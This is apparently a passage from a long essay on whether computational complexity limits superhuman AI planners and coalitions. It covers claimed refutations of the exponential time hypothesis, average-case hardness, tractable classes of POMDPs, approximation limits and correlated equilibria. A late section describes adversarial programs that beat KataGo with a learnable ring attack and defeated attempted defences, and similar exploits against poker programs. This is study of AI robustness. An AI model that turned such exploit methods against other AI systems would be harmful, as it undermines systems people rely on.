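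The finer running-time bounds are more at risk, and GeekWeek reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers relied on the hypothesis. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told WIRED that around 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV. Brunner and colleagues are more optimistic and propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε above zero, and the new algorithms don't come close to contradicting it.

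Many old bounds still hold after this substitution, with a slightly smaller exponent. One example is the bound for finding the shortest round trip through n points on a flat map, the idealised form of the relief truck's problem. Under the ETH, no algorithm can solve this problem in 2^f(n) steps if f(n) grows more slowly than √n. Under the older hypothesis, running times such as 2^(n^0.49) are still impossible. For a million points, ignoring constant factors, the bound drops from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to about 2⁸⁷¹.

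Some bounds lose more, because the substitute can't distinguish exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor. But some problems may gain nothing from the new algorithms. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses several problems whose solutions must form a connected network. The natural way to express this requirement as a formula uses about n log n variables, and the extra logarithm cancels the claimed speed-up.

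In game theory, the ETH matters mainly for approximate equilibria. In a game where two players each have n options, these are pairs of strategies from which neither player could gain more than a small fixed amount by switching, such as 1% of the largest payoff. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that an algorithm can find such a pair in about n^(log n) steps, because it needs to consider only strategies that mix a number of options proportional to log n. In 2016 Aviad Rubinstein proved that no algorithm can do much better, assuming a variant of the ETH in which the street-network problem behind PPAD takes exponential time.

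The new algorithms don't appear to refute Rubinstein's assumption. Translating the street-network problem into a formula and running them on it would shrink the exponent by less than a factor of log n, and his assumption allows for logarithmic factors. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2015) used the ETH itself to prove that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff also takes about n^(log n) steps. Brunner and colleagues' method seems to preserve a slightly weaker version of that bound, but their table of surviving bounds includes no equilibrium problems. Nobody seems to have published an assessment of either theorem since the announcements.

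AI models may also turn conjectured limits into proved ones. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each claimed to have separated VP from VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. Eurasia Review illustrates the claim with a map on which every road has its own symbol. If you multiply the symbols along each round trip and add up the products for all possible trips, you get an enormous polynomial. If the claim is correct, the arithmetic circuits needed to compute these polynomials grow faster than any polynomial function of the map's size. A dispatcher who needs only one affordable trip doesn't have to compute this polynomial, so the result would not show that planning the trip is hard.

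### Who gains from a mistaken limit

A true lower bound limits every planner, even if no one has proved it, while a false one limits only those who believe it. If a coalition's defence relies on a conjecture that some task is infeasible, and the conjecture is false, an opponent who finds the better algorithm first can do what the coalition had ruled out. Believing the conjecture makes this worse, because it leaves the coalition with no reason to look for the algorithm or prepare for its use.

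Something like this has happened with Cluster Editing, the problem of changing at most k links in a network so that it splits into separate groups, each with links between all its members. Cao and Chen conjectured that an algorithm could solve it in time subexponential in k. Other researchers soon showed that the conjecture is false if the ETH is true, which gave anyone who trusted the ETH a good reason to stop looking for such an algorithm. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now shows that any algorithm for 3-SAT can be converted into one for Cluster Editing with a corresponding running time, so Cao and Chen were right if the ETH is false. Even in that case, trusting the ETH would have done little harm here, because the conversion gives no such speed-up without a faster algorithm for 3-SAT.

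A discoverer's advantage also depends on how long the discovery stays private. OpenAI announced its result ten days after the date it gives for the proof. During that time it had no lead over Anthropic, if both companies' dates are right, but both had a lead over everyone else. In an AFP interview published by The Standard (2026), Paturi said releasing a proof does not give other researchers equal access to the tools that produced it. A coalition without comparable models might therefore keep learning of new algorithms later than its opponent, even if every result is eventually published.

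The coalition can at least avoid false confidence by treating a conjectured limit as uncertain. Williams had publicly doubted the ETH for years, so the coalition could have known it was in question. Doubting a conjecture doesn't give the coalition the missing algorithm, but it is a reason not to rest a defence on a single unproved limit.

A better growth rate may never matter in practice, and so far the ETH claims support that view. No planner, human or superhuman, could write down a formula with 2⁴²⁰ conditions. Majdoddin writes that "No SAT running time in this paper is usable", and Impagliazzo told AFP that he expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone, though he added that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough. But Majdoddin calculates that no algorithm using the same kind of grid recursion and the same translation from 3-SAT can beat older methods on general formulas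 with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a usable gain would need a different idea.

A discovery can be useful without refuting any conjecture, though. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a mathematical weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company estimated that the attack cut the work of recovering a key in the scheme's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and said it had successfully attacked two such keys. The attack still takes exponential time. A planner hoping to benefit from a private discovery would therefore do better to look for speedups like this one, at problem sizes that occur in practice, than to try to refute a famous conjecture.

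## Are real planning problems as hard as the worst ones?

The completeness results guarantee only that some instances are hard. The tiling game behind the NEXP result is artificial, and no coalition will face it. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) make a similar complaint about the simpler of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's hardness proofs, in which the planner gets no information about the hidden state. Real planners usually get some, so their instances may be much easier than the worst ones.

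### Hard on average, but over what?

To say that most instances of a problem are hard, we need to know how often each instance comes up. Leonid Levin made this precise in 1986 by pairing each problem with a probability distribution over its instances. Typical-case hardness means that most instances drawn from that distribution take very long to solve.

Averaging running times directly is a poor way to measure average difficulty, because the result can depend too much on the computer. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on almost every instance of size n, but 2ⁿ steps on one instance in 2ⁿ. Its average is about n² + 1. On a slower computer that squares every running time, the rare instance takes 4ⁿ steps and adds 2ⁿ to the average. Levin's definition takes a small power of each running time before averaging, so this kind of slowdown doesn't change whether the algorithm counts as efficient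 on average.

Levin also found a problem that is complete in this sense, a version of tiling with randomly drawn instances. If some algorithm were fast on average for it, every NP problem would have an algorithm that is fast on average, for any distribution whose probabilities are easy to compute. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, depending on this and related questions:

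| World | What would be true there |
|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as strong, so every NP problem is easy |
| Heuristica | Some NP instances are hard, but finding them takes about as long as solving them |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but nobody can produce hard instances together with their solutions |
| Minicrypt | People can produce hard instances with known solutions, which allows secret-key encryption but not public-key encryption |
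| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible too |

Most cryptographers think we live in Cryptomania, because some public-key schemes have survived decades of attack. If they are right, some distributions produce mostly hard instances. But cryptographers designed those distributions to be hard, so sieges, elections or trade disputes may not resemble them.

Nobody has written down a distribution of planning problems for politics or conflict. Allen and Zilberstein remark in *Complexity of Decentralized Control* that an "average" planning problem is often ill-defined. Past conflicts are few and unlike each other, and an opponent may be able to choose which problem the planner faces. The five worlds also concern only NP. Even in Algorithmica, planning for a team would take more than polynomial time on some instances.

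### Random formulas and real maps

Random 3-SAT has an explicit distribution and plenty of measurements. The usual method fixes the number of variables, then builds each condition by picking three variables at random and giving each a random preferred value. A condition holds if at least one of its three variables has the value that condition prefers.

The difficulty of a random formula depends mainly on its ratio of conditions to variables. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, give the critical ratio as about 4.267. Almost every formula well below that ratio has a satisfying assignment, and almost none well above it does. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, ran a standard solver, MiniSat, on random formulas with 75 variables and counted how often it had to guess a variable's value. The median count was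 low at low ratios, peaked near 4.26 and then fell.

With few conditions, there are so many solutions that a solver soon finds one. With many conditions, most partial assignments quickly produce a contradiction, so the solver can drop them early. Near the critical ratio, the solver can assign many variables before reaching a contradiction.

Averages can also be misleading at the critical ratio. Each condition rules out one eighth of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and m conditions has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. For 75 variables and 320 conditions, this is about 10,000, yet roughly half of these formulas have no solution. The average is high because a minority of the formulas have enormous numbers of solutions.

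Formulas well above the critical ratio are easy only compared with those near it. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that solvers of MiniSat's general type need exponentially many steps to refute almost all random formulas at any fixed ratio well above the critical one. Adding conditions makes the exponent smaller, but the growth is still exponential.

Both papers also gave random formulas to language models. Hazra and colleagues used formulas with at most ten variables. Most models' accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region, though DeepSeek R1 did much better. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5, and found that they had very limited ability to handle formulas with more than 25 variables. Newer models have since replaced all of these. More importantly, MiniSat solves formulas of this size easily, and a model that can run code can call it. These results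 measure unaided reasoning, which doesn't limit an AI planner with ordinary software.

Large route-planning problems from real maps have proved easier to solve than the theory might suggest. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, 855,597 units long. The number of possible round trips has about 99,000 digits. By June, according to Eurasia Review, researchers had proved that no trip could be more than 69 units shorter, a difference of less than a hundredth of one percent. In May 2004 they proved that Helsgaun's trip was the shortest, using the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor. *Complexity no Bar to AI* also cites an exact solution for 85,900 cities and a tour of 1,904,711 cities known by 2007 to be within 0.0474% of the shortest.

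These successes don't contradict NP-completeness, since each concerns a single instance. A map also has structure that helps, because two towns that are both near a third must be near each other. The conditions in a random formula have no such relationship. Helsgaun found the best trip through Sweden fourteen months before anyone could prove it was the best. A planner in a contest can usually act on a plan without such a proof.

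Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001, offers one explanation for why bad instances are rare in practice. It assumes that an adversary picks the worst instance it can and that the numbers are then changed slightly at random, and it measures the algorithm's average running time over those changes. Suppose a relief truck can carry some of 40 crates, which weigh 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each with a value equal to its weight. A simple algorithm lists all loads that no other load beats on both weight and value. Here no load beats any other, so the list has 2⁴⁰ entries, over a trillion. Now suppose the values are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each varies at random within a window of width 0.01, because nobody knows exactly what a crate is worth. René Beier, Heiko Röglin and Berthold Vöcking proved that the expected length of the list grows no faster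 than n²/w, where n is the number of crates and w is the width of the window. For 40 crates, that bound is about 160,000 entries, ignoring a constant factor.

Noise of this kind can't make every planning problem easy. Disturbing the rewards in a POMDP very slightly barely changes any policy's expected total reward, so the best policy for the disturbed problem is nearly the best for the original. A method that solved the disturbed problems quickly would therefore quickly find near-optimal policies for all POMDPs. Golowich and colleagues cite proofs that finding such policies is PSPACE-hard, even with a fixed permitted error, so making POMDPs easier to solve requires some other kind of structure.

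### Structure that makes teams easier

How hard planning is for a team depends largely on how its members affect each other. Allen and Zilberstein study teams whose combined observations reveal the full state. The table applies their results to two truck drivers who plan together but can't communicate afterward.

| How the drivers affect each other | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Not at all | P-complete |
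| Only through a joint reward, such as a bonus if both supply the same camp | NP-complete |
| Through what they do and see, although each has a separate score and the team's reward is the sum | NEXP-complete |
| Only through particular events, such as one driver clearing a road the other needs | NEXP-complete |
| Only by changing which actions the other can take, such as using the only rowboat | NEXP-complete |

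Independent movements and observations reduce the complexity from NEXP to NP, but independent rewards alone don't reduce it. Allen and Zilberstein prove the result about rewards by adapting the tiling game so that one agent's answers change the other agent's part of the world, which affects the other agent's own score. The game therefore still tests whether the two answers fit together, even without a joint reward.

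The case of particular events is easier when there are few of them. The problem is in NP if the number of dependencies between the drivers grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. This is because a known algorithm takes time exponential in the number of dependencies, which is then polynomial in the number of states. With a million states, about 20 dependencies would be manageable.

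A coalition can sometimes create this structure on purpose. If each ally operates in its own sector, and events in one sector don't affect the others, only the shared goal connects their plans. Dividing the work this way excludes some good joint plans, such as ones where one ally's attack opens a road for another, so the coalition gives up some performance to get an easier problem.

Planning is also easier when members are interchangeable. If 100 members each follow one of three policies, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, a number with 48 digits. If it doesn't matter who follows which policy, only the number of members following each one matters, and there are 5,151 possibilities. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) uses this kind of counting to make a class of Dec-POMDPs tractable in the number of agents. But the number of policies available to a single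 member still grows doubly exponentially with the horizon.

### Observations that say enough

For a lone planner, Golowich and colleagues show that informative observations are enough to avoid exponential time. They call a POMDP γ-observable if, at every step and for any two beliefs b and b′ about the hidden state,

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁.

A belief is a probability distribution over states, Ob is the distribution of observations that b predicts, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The condition therefore requires beliefs that differ a lot to predict noticeably different observations. Someone who listens for the tiger and hears correctly 85% of the time has γ = 0.7. The condition doesn't restrict how the world changes, which a planner often can't control. It depends on the sensors, and a planner can sometimes buy better ones.

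Under this condition, an algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in time

H · (OA)^(C log(SH/ε) / γ⁴),

where S, A and O are the numbers of states, actions and observations, H is the horizon and C is a constant. For fixed γ and ε, this is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows roughly like n^(log n), which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than 2ⁿ.

The algorithm works because informative observations make the distant past irrelevant. If a planner forgets everything it knew and starts again from a uniform belief, then after t more observations the expected difference between its belief and the correct one is at most S(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ. The policy therefore needs to react only to a recent window of history.

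The guarantee is still far from practical. With γ = 1/2 and 100 states, this bound takes 143 steps to fall below 0.01. Observability requires at least as many observations as states, so even with only two actions there are at least 200¹⁴³ possible 143-step windows, a number with 330 digits. Beliefs may converge much faster in a particular case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

It also isn't enough for every pair of states to look different. Suppose two bridges can each be open or closed, and each day a dispatcher hears the status of one of them, chosen at random. Any two of the four states produce different patterns of reports. But "both open or both closed, with equal odds" predicts the same reports as "exactly one open, with equal odds", so the condition fails. Golowich and colleagues show that, under the ETH, planning can take close to exponential time when only pairs of states are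 distinguishable.

They also use the ETH to prove that no algorithm for observable POMDPs can be much faster than theirs. That bound should be re-examined now that the ETH is probably false. A polynomial-time algorithm still seems unlikely, because their reduction would turn it into an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes roughly 2^√n steps, far fewer than either OpenAI's or Anthropic's algorithm takes.

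Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) prove in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that computing the best γ for which a given model is γ-observable is NP-hard. They propose a weaker condition, ρ-decodability. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if, at each step, there is a rule that guesses the state from the latest observation alone and is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. Linear programming finds the best rule and the best ρ in polynomial time. For any fixed ρ, planning to within a small error again takes quasi-polynomial time.

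If ρ is 1/2, the chance that ten guesses in a row are all wrong is below one in a thousand. So the planner can be nearly sure that at least one of its last ten guesses was right. If it knew which one, it could ignore everything earlier. Since it doesn't, the algorithm tracks the probability that the most recent correct guess was one step ago, two steps ago and so on.

Every POMDP is decodable to some degree, because blind guessing achieves ρ = 1/S. But the running time has 1/ρ in the exponent, so the theorem helps only if ρ stays well above zero as the model grows. In a conflict, the hidden state includes what the other side intends, and an opponent who can make one intention look like many others lowers ρ.

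*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) shows that some tractable subclasses of POMDPs stay tractable when planners don't know which of several environments they are in.

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard if the players' combined observations are informative but not shared, or shared but uninformative. If the players share informative observations, and the sharing meets some restrictions, an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time. Sharing everything each player saw and did, one step late, meets those restrictions. Finding the best joint policy for a team requires further assumptions.

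Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, extend this to teams that also decide what to tell each other, with a penalty for communicating. Their central condition is that each member already knows the information and actions of everyone who influences it, directly or indirectly. With a few further conditions, they give examples that can be solved in quasi-polynomial time. One further condition is that members decide what to share using only what everybody already knows. If they may also use private information, finding the best joint policy is NP-hard. Without the central condition, even near-optimal planning is PSPACE-hard.

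A fleet of vehicles from one company could meet these conditions. They are hard for an alliance to meet, because governments keep secrets from their allies and often decide whether to share a secret based on what it is.

### Easy cases and hard cores

The travelling-salesman records are only limited evidence that real cases are easy and the theorems therefore irrelevant. The same is true of the solvers that, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, handle planning problems with millions of variables and conditions. People tend to publish the instances they managed to solve, and these are problems in NP with complete and accurate data. The conditions known to make planning easy, such as informative observations, shared information and few dependencies, are least likely to hold among wary allies who face a secretive opponent.

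*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, an online essay, draws the opposite inference. It finds NP-hard problems in meeting schedules, wedding seating and errands, and concludes that even superhuman intelligences will struggle with them. It points out that 15 stops allow trillions of routes. However, a method from 1962 finds the shortest round trip through n stops in about n²2ⁿ steps. For 15 stops that is around 7 million steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second, so NP-hardness is little guide to the difficulty of a small instance. When a reader pointed to published counter-arguments, including that a planner can add hardware or solve a different problem instead, the essay's author mostly agreed and called complexity a "soft limit in some circumstances".

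Encryption is better evidence for hard cores, because people deliberately generate instances that nobody can solve in practice. It is less clear whether such cores arise without a designer. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman studied "backdoors", small sets of variables that make the rest of a formula easy to solve once they have values. They found that some formulas from planning and hardware design had thousands of variables but backdoors of a few dozen or fewer. A solver that knows a backdoor of 20 yes/no variables has to try about a million cases at most, so the formula's hard core is small enough to search.

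To decide between the two inferences, researchers would need planning problems from real operations, collected before anyone had tried to solve them. They could then measure how solving time grows as they add members, lengthen the horizon and include finer detail. If real cases are easy, backdoors should stay small and solving time should grow roughly polynomially. If hard cores are common, solving time should start to grow exponentially at some size, even for the best solvers. Eurasia Review recommends that routing software report how far its plan might be from the best one. Years of such reports from ordinary use would show how often solvers get stuck with a large gap.

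Nobody seems to have done this for alliances or conflicts, where even the list of possible states is a matter of judgement. Logistics and network defence are better places to start, because planners in those fields already use explicit models to which Dobson and colleagues' test could be applied now. If ρ stayed near 1/2 as the models became more detailed, that would favour the first inference, at least for a lone planner. If ρ fell towards 1/S, their theorem would not show that the problem is easy, though it might still be easy for some other reason.

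## How far do approximation and heuristics get around the limits?

A planner that can't find the best plan can look for a method with an approximation guarantee, which is a proof that the method's plans always come within a stated distance of the best one. It can also use a heuristic, without knowing how far the resulting plan falls short. Or it can solve an easier problem, such as finding an arrangement that no player wants to leave, even if it isn't the best one.

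Seuken and Zilberstein point out that theoretical computer scientists reserve "approximation algorithm" for methods with a guarantee, while AI researchers use the term more loosely. An "approximate" planner in an AI paper may therefore have no guarantee on the quality of its plans.

### Near-optimal plans for one planner

Some NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that are guaranteed to come very close to the best answer. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found polynomial-time algorithms for the problem of finding the shortest round trip through points on a flat map. The algorithms can guarantee a trip at most 1% longer than the shortest one, or within any other fixed percentage.

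POMDPs are much harder to approximate. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) proves that, when no reward is negative, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a policy that earns at least 1 − ε times as much as the best one, for any ε below 1, unless P = NP. With ε = 0.9, the policy would need to earn only a tenth of the maximum. The result holds even for policies that react only to the latest observation. A policy that reacts to the whole history may be too long to write down in polynomial time, so for those policies the paper considers only estimating what the best one earns. Even that cannot be done in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE.

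One of their proofs starts from a 3-SAT formula with m conditions and builds a game that draws one condition at random. The planner observes nothing, so it has to assign values to the variables without knowing which condition it must satisfy. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the planner can always pass. Otherwise, every assignment breaks at least one condition, so the planner fails with probability at least 1/m.

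That gap is too small to rule out a loose approximation. Lusena and colleagues widen it by chaining m² copies of the game and paying a reward of 1 only if the planner passes all of them. The best possible result for an unsatisfiable formula is then at most

(1 − 1/m)^(m²) ≤ e^(−m),

which for 20 conditions is about two in a billion. The best policy is therefore worth either 1 or almost nothing, and even a very loose approximation would show which.

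Among policies that react only to the latest observation, finding one at least as good as the average is also impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof uses a game in which only an optimal policy earns anything, so only an optimal policy reaches the average.

Accepting a plan within a fixed number of points of the best doesn't make planning easier if rewards have no upper limit. Multiplying every reward by a large enough number makes an error of ten points negligible, so an algorithm with that guarantee could reach any desired accuracy. This scaling isn't possible if the total reward has a cap, for example if it is the probability of reaching a goal. For such cases, Lusena and colleagues cite an algorithm by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko that comes within a fixed error of the best plan, provided that only a bounded number of states look alike.

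Despite these limits, Lusena and colleagues expect existing methods to be both fast and close to optimal on many instances. But if the usual conjectures hold, no fast method can guarantee near-optimal results on every instance.

### Near-optimal plans for a team

The tiling reduction left open whether a team could quickly find a joint policy slightly worse than the best. Chaining copies of the tiling game can't settle this, because a single fault lowers a joint policy's value so little that the board with 2¹⁰⁰ squares would need around 2²⁰⁰ copies.

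In *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003) found complexity bounds that approximation cannot lower. Seuken and Zilberstein summarise the result as showing that finding a joint policy within ε of the best is NEXP-hard. Goldman and Zilberstein (2003), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Agents*, report that this holds even if the members' combined observations reveal the exact state. "Approximate" here means within a set distance of the best total reward, whereas Lusena and colleagues guarantee a fraction of it.

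Rabinovich and colleagues model a team as the witnesses in a multi-prover interactive protocol, a formal version of a detective questioning people in separate rooms. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund had proved in 1990 that, for any yes-or-no problem in NEXP, a detective with little time can choose random questions so that two separated witnesses can always pass if the answer is yes, and almost always fail if it is no, whatever they say. Roughly speaking, the detective makes the witnesses answer from a highly redundant record of their solution, in which a single fault shows up in many places. If a team's reward is 1 for passing such an interview, its best joint policy has an expected reward of either 1 or almost 0. Fitting the interview into a small Dec-POMDP takes more work, because the game's state is too small to store whole questions.

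The result for teams is stronger in one way than the result for lone planners, because it rules out a fast, general method with this guarantee even if P = NP. But the published paper is only two pages long, and both surveys cite the result without reproving it.

Teams can go somewhat further without a guarantee. Seuken and Zilberstein compare methods on the two-person tiger problem, where checking every joint policy for four steps means evaluating about 2 × 10¹⁴ pairs. A search algorithm called MAA* found the best pair after evaluating 344 million, by discarding plans that would fall short even if someone later told both agents where the tiger was. For five steps, it would have needed more than 2 × 10¹⁴ evaluations. A heuristic that improves one member's policy at a time reached seven steps, but it can get stuck like the two truck drivers who both have instructions to go south. These figures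 date from 2005, and they show the heuristic getting only three steps further than MAA* on a problem with two doors.

### Replacing the best plan with a stable one

Players whose interests partly conflict may settle for a stable arrangement such as a Nash equilibrium, but finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players. In the 1970s, Robert Aumann proposed a looser notion, the correlated equilibrium, in which the players may all react to a shared source of randomness.

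Suppose two trucks from different organisations meet at a one-lane bridge. A truck that crosses alone gains 1 point, a truck that waits gets 0, and if both cross they collide and lose 10 points each. A signal shows "go" to one driver, chosen at random, and "wait" to the other. A driver who sees "wait" knows that the other is about to cross, and would lose 10 points by disobeying. A driver who sees "go" knows that the other is waiting, and would give up 1 point by disobeying. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each gets half a point on average if both obey. Without the signal, the only Nash equilibrium in which both drivers use the same strategy has each crossing with probability 1/11, for an average of 0 points.

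The shared signal also makes the computation easier. If two players each have k options, a correlated equilibrium is a table of k² probabilities, one for each combination of recommendations. Because the payoffs are known, the requirement that no player gains by disobeying can be written as linear inequalities in these probabilities, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time. In a Nash equilibrium, the players must also choose independently, so each probability in the table is the product of two unknown probabilities, and linear programming can't handle such products.

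Players can even reach correlated equilibrium without a mediator or any knowledge of each other's payoffs. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) gives a rule called regret-matching. After each round, a player who has just chosen option a calculates its regret for another option b, which is how much more it would have earned by playing b every time it played a in the past. It then switches to b with a probability proportional to that regret, and otherwise repeats a. If every player follows this rule, the record of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria.

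To see why, we can imagine a mediator who picks a past round at random and tells each player to repeat what it did then. A player told to play a could gain by playing b only if, on average over all the rounds in which it played a, b would have given it a higher payoff. That average gain is the regret that the rule drives towards zero. The convergence applies to the whole record of play, so behaviour in any single round may still be far from an equilibrium.

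Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows how fast such learning can be. The simplest measure of regret compares a player's total payoff over n rounds with what its best single option would have earned:

Regretₙ = (1/n) · [maxₐ Σᵢ uₐⁱ − Σᵢ u_(aⁱ)ⁱ],

where uₐⁱ is what option a would have paid in round i and aⁱ is the option the player actually chose. Always choosing the option with the best record so far does badly by this measure, because an opponent who can predict the choice can make it pay nothing every time. Any rule without randomness has this weakness. A rule called exponential weights avoids it by choosing options at random, with higher probabilities for options that have paid well. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are k options, its expected regret is at most

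2 √(ln k / n).

With 10 options, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 92,000 rounds, and with 1,000 options it takes only three times as long. Low regret of this simple kind leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players cannot gain by ignoring their recommendations altogether but might gain by disobeying particular ones. In 2007, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to convert any such rule into one with low swap regret, the kind that regret-matching reduces. Low swap regret leads to a full correlated equilibrium.

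This success comes from solving a different problem. In the bridge example, always letting the same truck cross first is also a correlated equilibrium, even though the other driver never gains anything. A coalition that reaches a correlated equilibrium by learning may still miss most of the possible benefits.

It also relies on each player having a manageable number of options. In planning over time, each option is a whole policy, and the team member with two actions and two signals has over two billion policies at horizon 5. Exponential weights would still need fewer than a million rounds to bring the bound down to 0.01, but a straightforward implementation would have to update over two billion weights in every round.

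Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, show that this obstacle can be fundamental. They study games in which a strategy is a point in a many-dimensional shape with flat faces, such as a way of dividing traffic among routes. Finding an approximate correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. They also prove, without assuming any conjecture, that the number of rounds a learner needs to reduce its swap regret to an inverse polynomial in the number of dimensions may be exponential in that number. The complexity of finding a correlated equilibrium is still open for games written as a tree of successive moves.

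Weaker requirements can still be met efficiently. If the permitted error is a fixed constant, recent algorithms take polynomial time, but the number of rounds grows exponentially as the error shrinks. The requirement can also be weakened by protecting players against fewer kinds of deviation. Learning rules can reach coarse correlated equilibria even in games with exponentially many strategies, and there are efficient algorithms for several intermediate notions.

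The choice matters when an opponent is trying to exploit the learner. Hartline compares what an opponent can gain with what it would get by announcing a fixed strategy and letting the learner respond as well as possible. A clever opponent can do better than that if the learner's rule guarantees only the simple kind of low regret, but not if the rule has low swap regret, which is the hardest guarantee to achieve in very large games.

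### What game-playing programs have achieved

Go, poker, Diplomacy and Stratego are good tests of heuristics, because people have spent decades trying to play them well. Most of the landmark results in them date from before 2025.

John Robson proved in 1983 that Go on an n × n board, under Japanese rules, is EXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm plays it perfectly on boards of every size. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one on the standard 19 × 19 board. One neural network selected plausible moves, another estimated who was winning, and a tree search used both networks to look ahead along the most promising lines. Robson's theorem doesn't apply to a board of fixed size, and AlphaGo only had to make fewer serious mistakes than Lee.

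Poker programs grew out of regret-matching. Counterfactual regret minimization, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, applies the same idea separately at each decision point, so the program never has to list whole strategies. When one player's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies of two players using this method approach a Nash equilibrium. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a refined version on two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They calculated the best response to their program's strategy and found that even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand on average, a guarantee that applies only to this game.

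That calculation isn't feasible for larger forms of poker. Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. With six players, even someone playing an exact Nash equilibrium strategy could still lose if two opponents both changed their play. Pluribus's designers therefore judged it by its results against people.

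Diplomacy is the game closest to the subject of coalitions, because its seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and break them. In 2021 researchers at Meta found that a program trained only against itself learned conventions that clashed with those of programs trained on human games. Their next program, Cicero, penalised plans that people would be unlikely to choose, and used a language model to negotiate. In 40 anonymous online games in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Meta didn't tell the other players that they were facing an AI, so the games don't show how Cicero would have fared if the other six had known and combined against it.

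In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. DeepMind's DeepNash reached the all-time top three on a large online platform in 2022, after a very expensive training run. In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a program that was far stronger than the best human players and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. It learned by playing itself and, unlike DeepNash, searched ahead during play. Hidden information puts POMDPs and Dec-POMDPs in their high complexity classes, but even massive amounts of it haven't kept people ahead of machines at Stratego.

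These results undermine any argument that intractability alone will keep an AI from outplaying people. They are much weaker evidence about how close the programs come to perfect play, because the human champions also used heuristics.

### Opponents who look for the weak point

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. Their program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned which positions made KataGo blunder. After training, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it.

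The most effective attack gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the stones. The same attack worked against other strong Go programs that the adversary had never played. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023 without a computer's help during play.

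In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-built examples of the ring attack, alternating between training new adversaries and training KataGo to resist them, and replacing KataGo's neural network with one of a different type. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with new variations on the ring. The results show that a program can be far better than any human at ordinary Go and still lose to a method that people can learn, though they don't rule out a lasting defence.

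In a similar case from poker, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested several leading no-limit programs in 2017 with a simple procedure that searches only a little way ahead for a profitable reply. The procedure won heavily against the programs, though all of them played well against ordinary opponents.

In the theory, too, beating the usual opponents is different from being safe against every opponent. Playing many games against the usual opponents can settle whether a plan beats them. Being safe against every opponent is what Allen calls "all-out" competition. An attacker who knows the plan needs only one good reply, and in large games nobody can check every possible reply.

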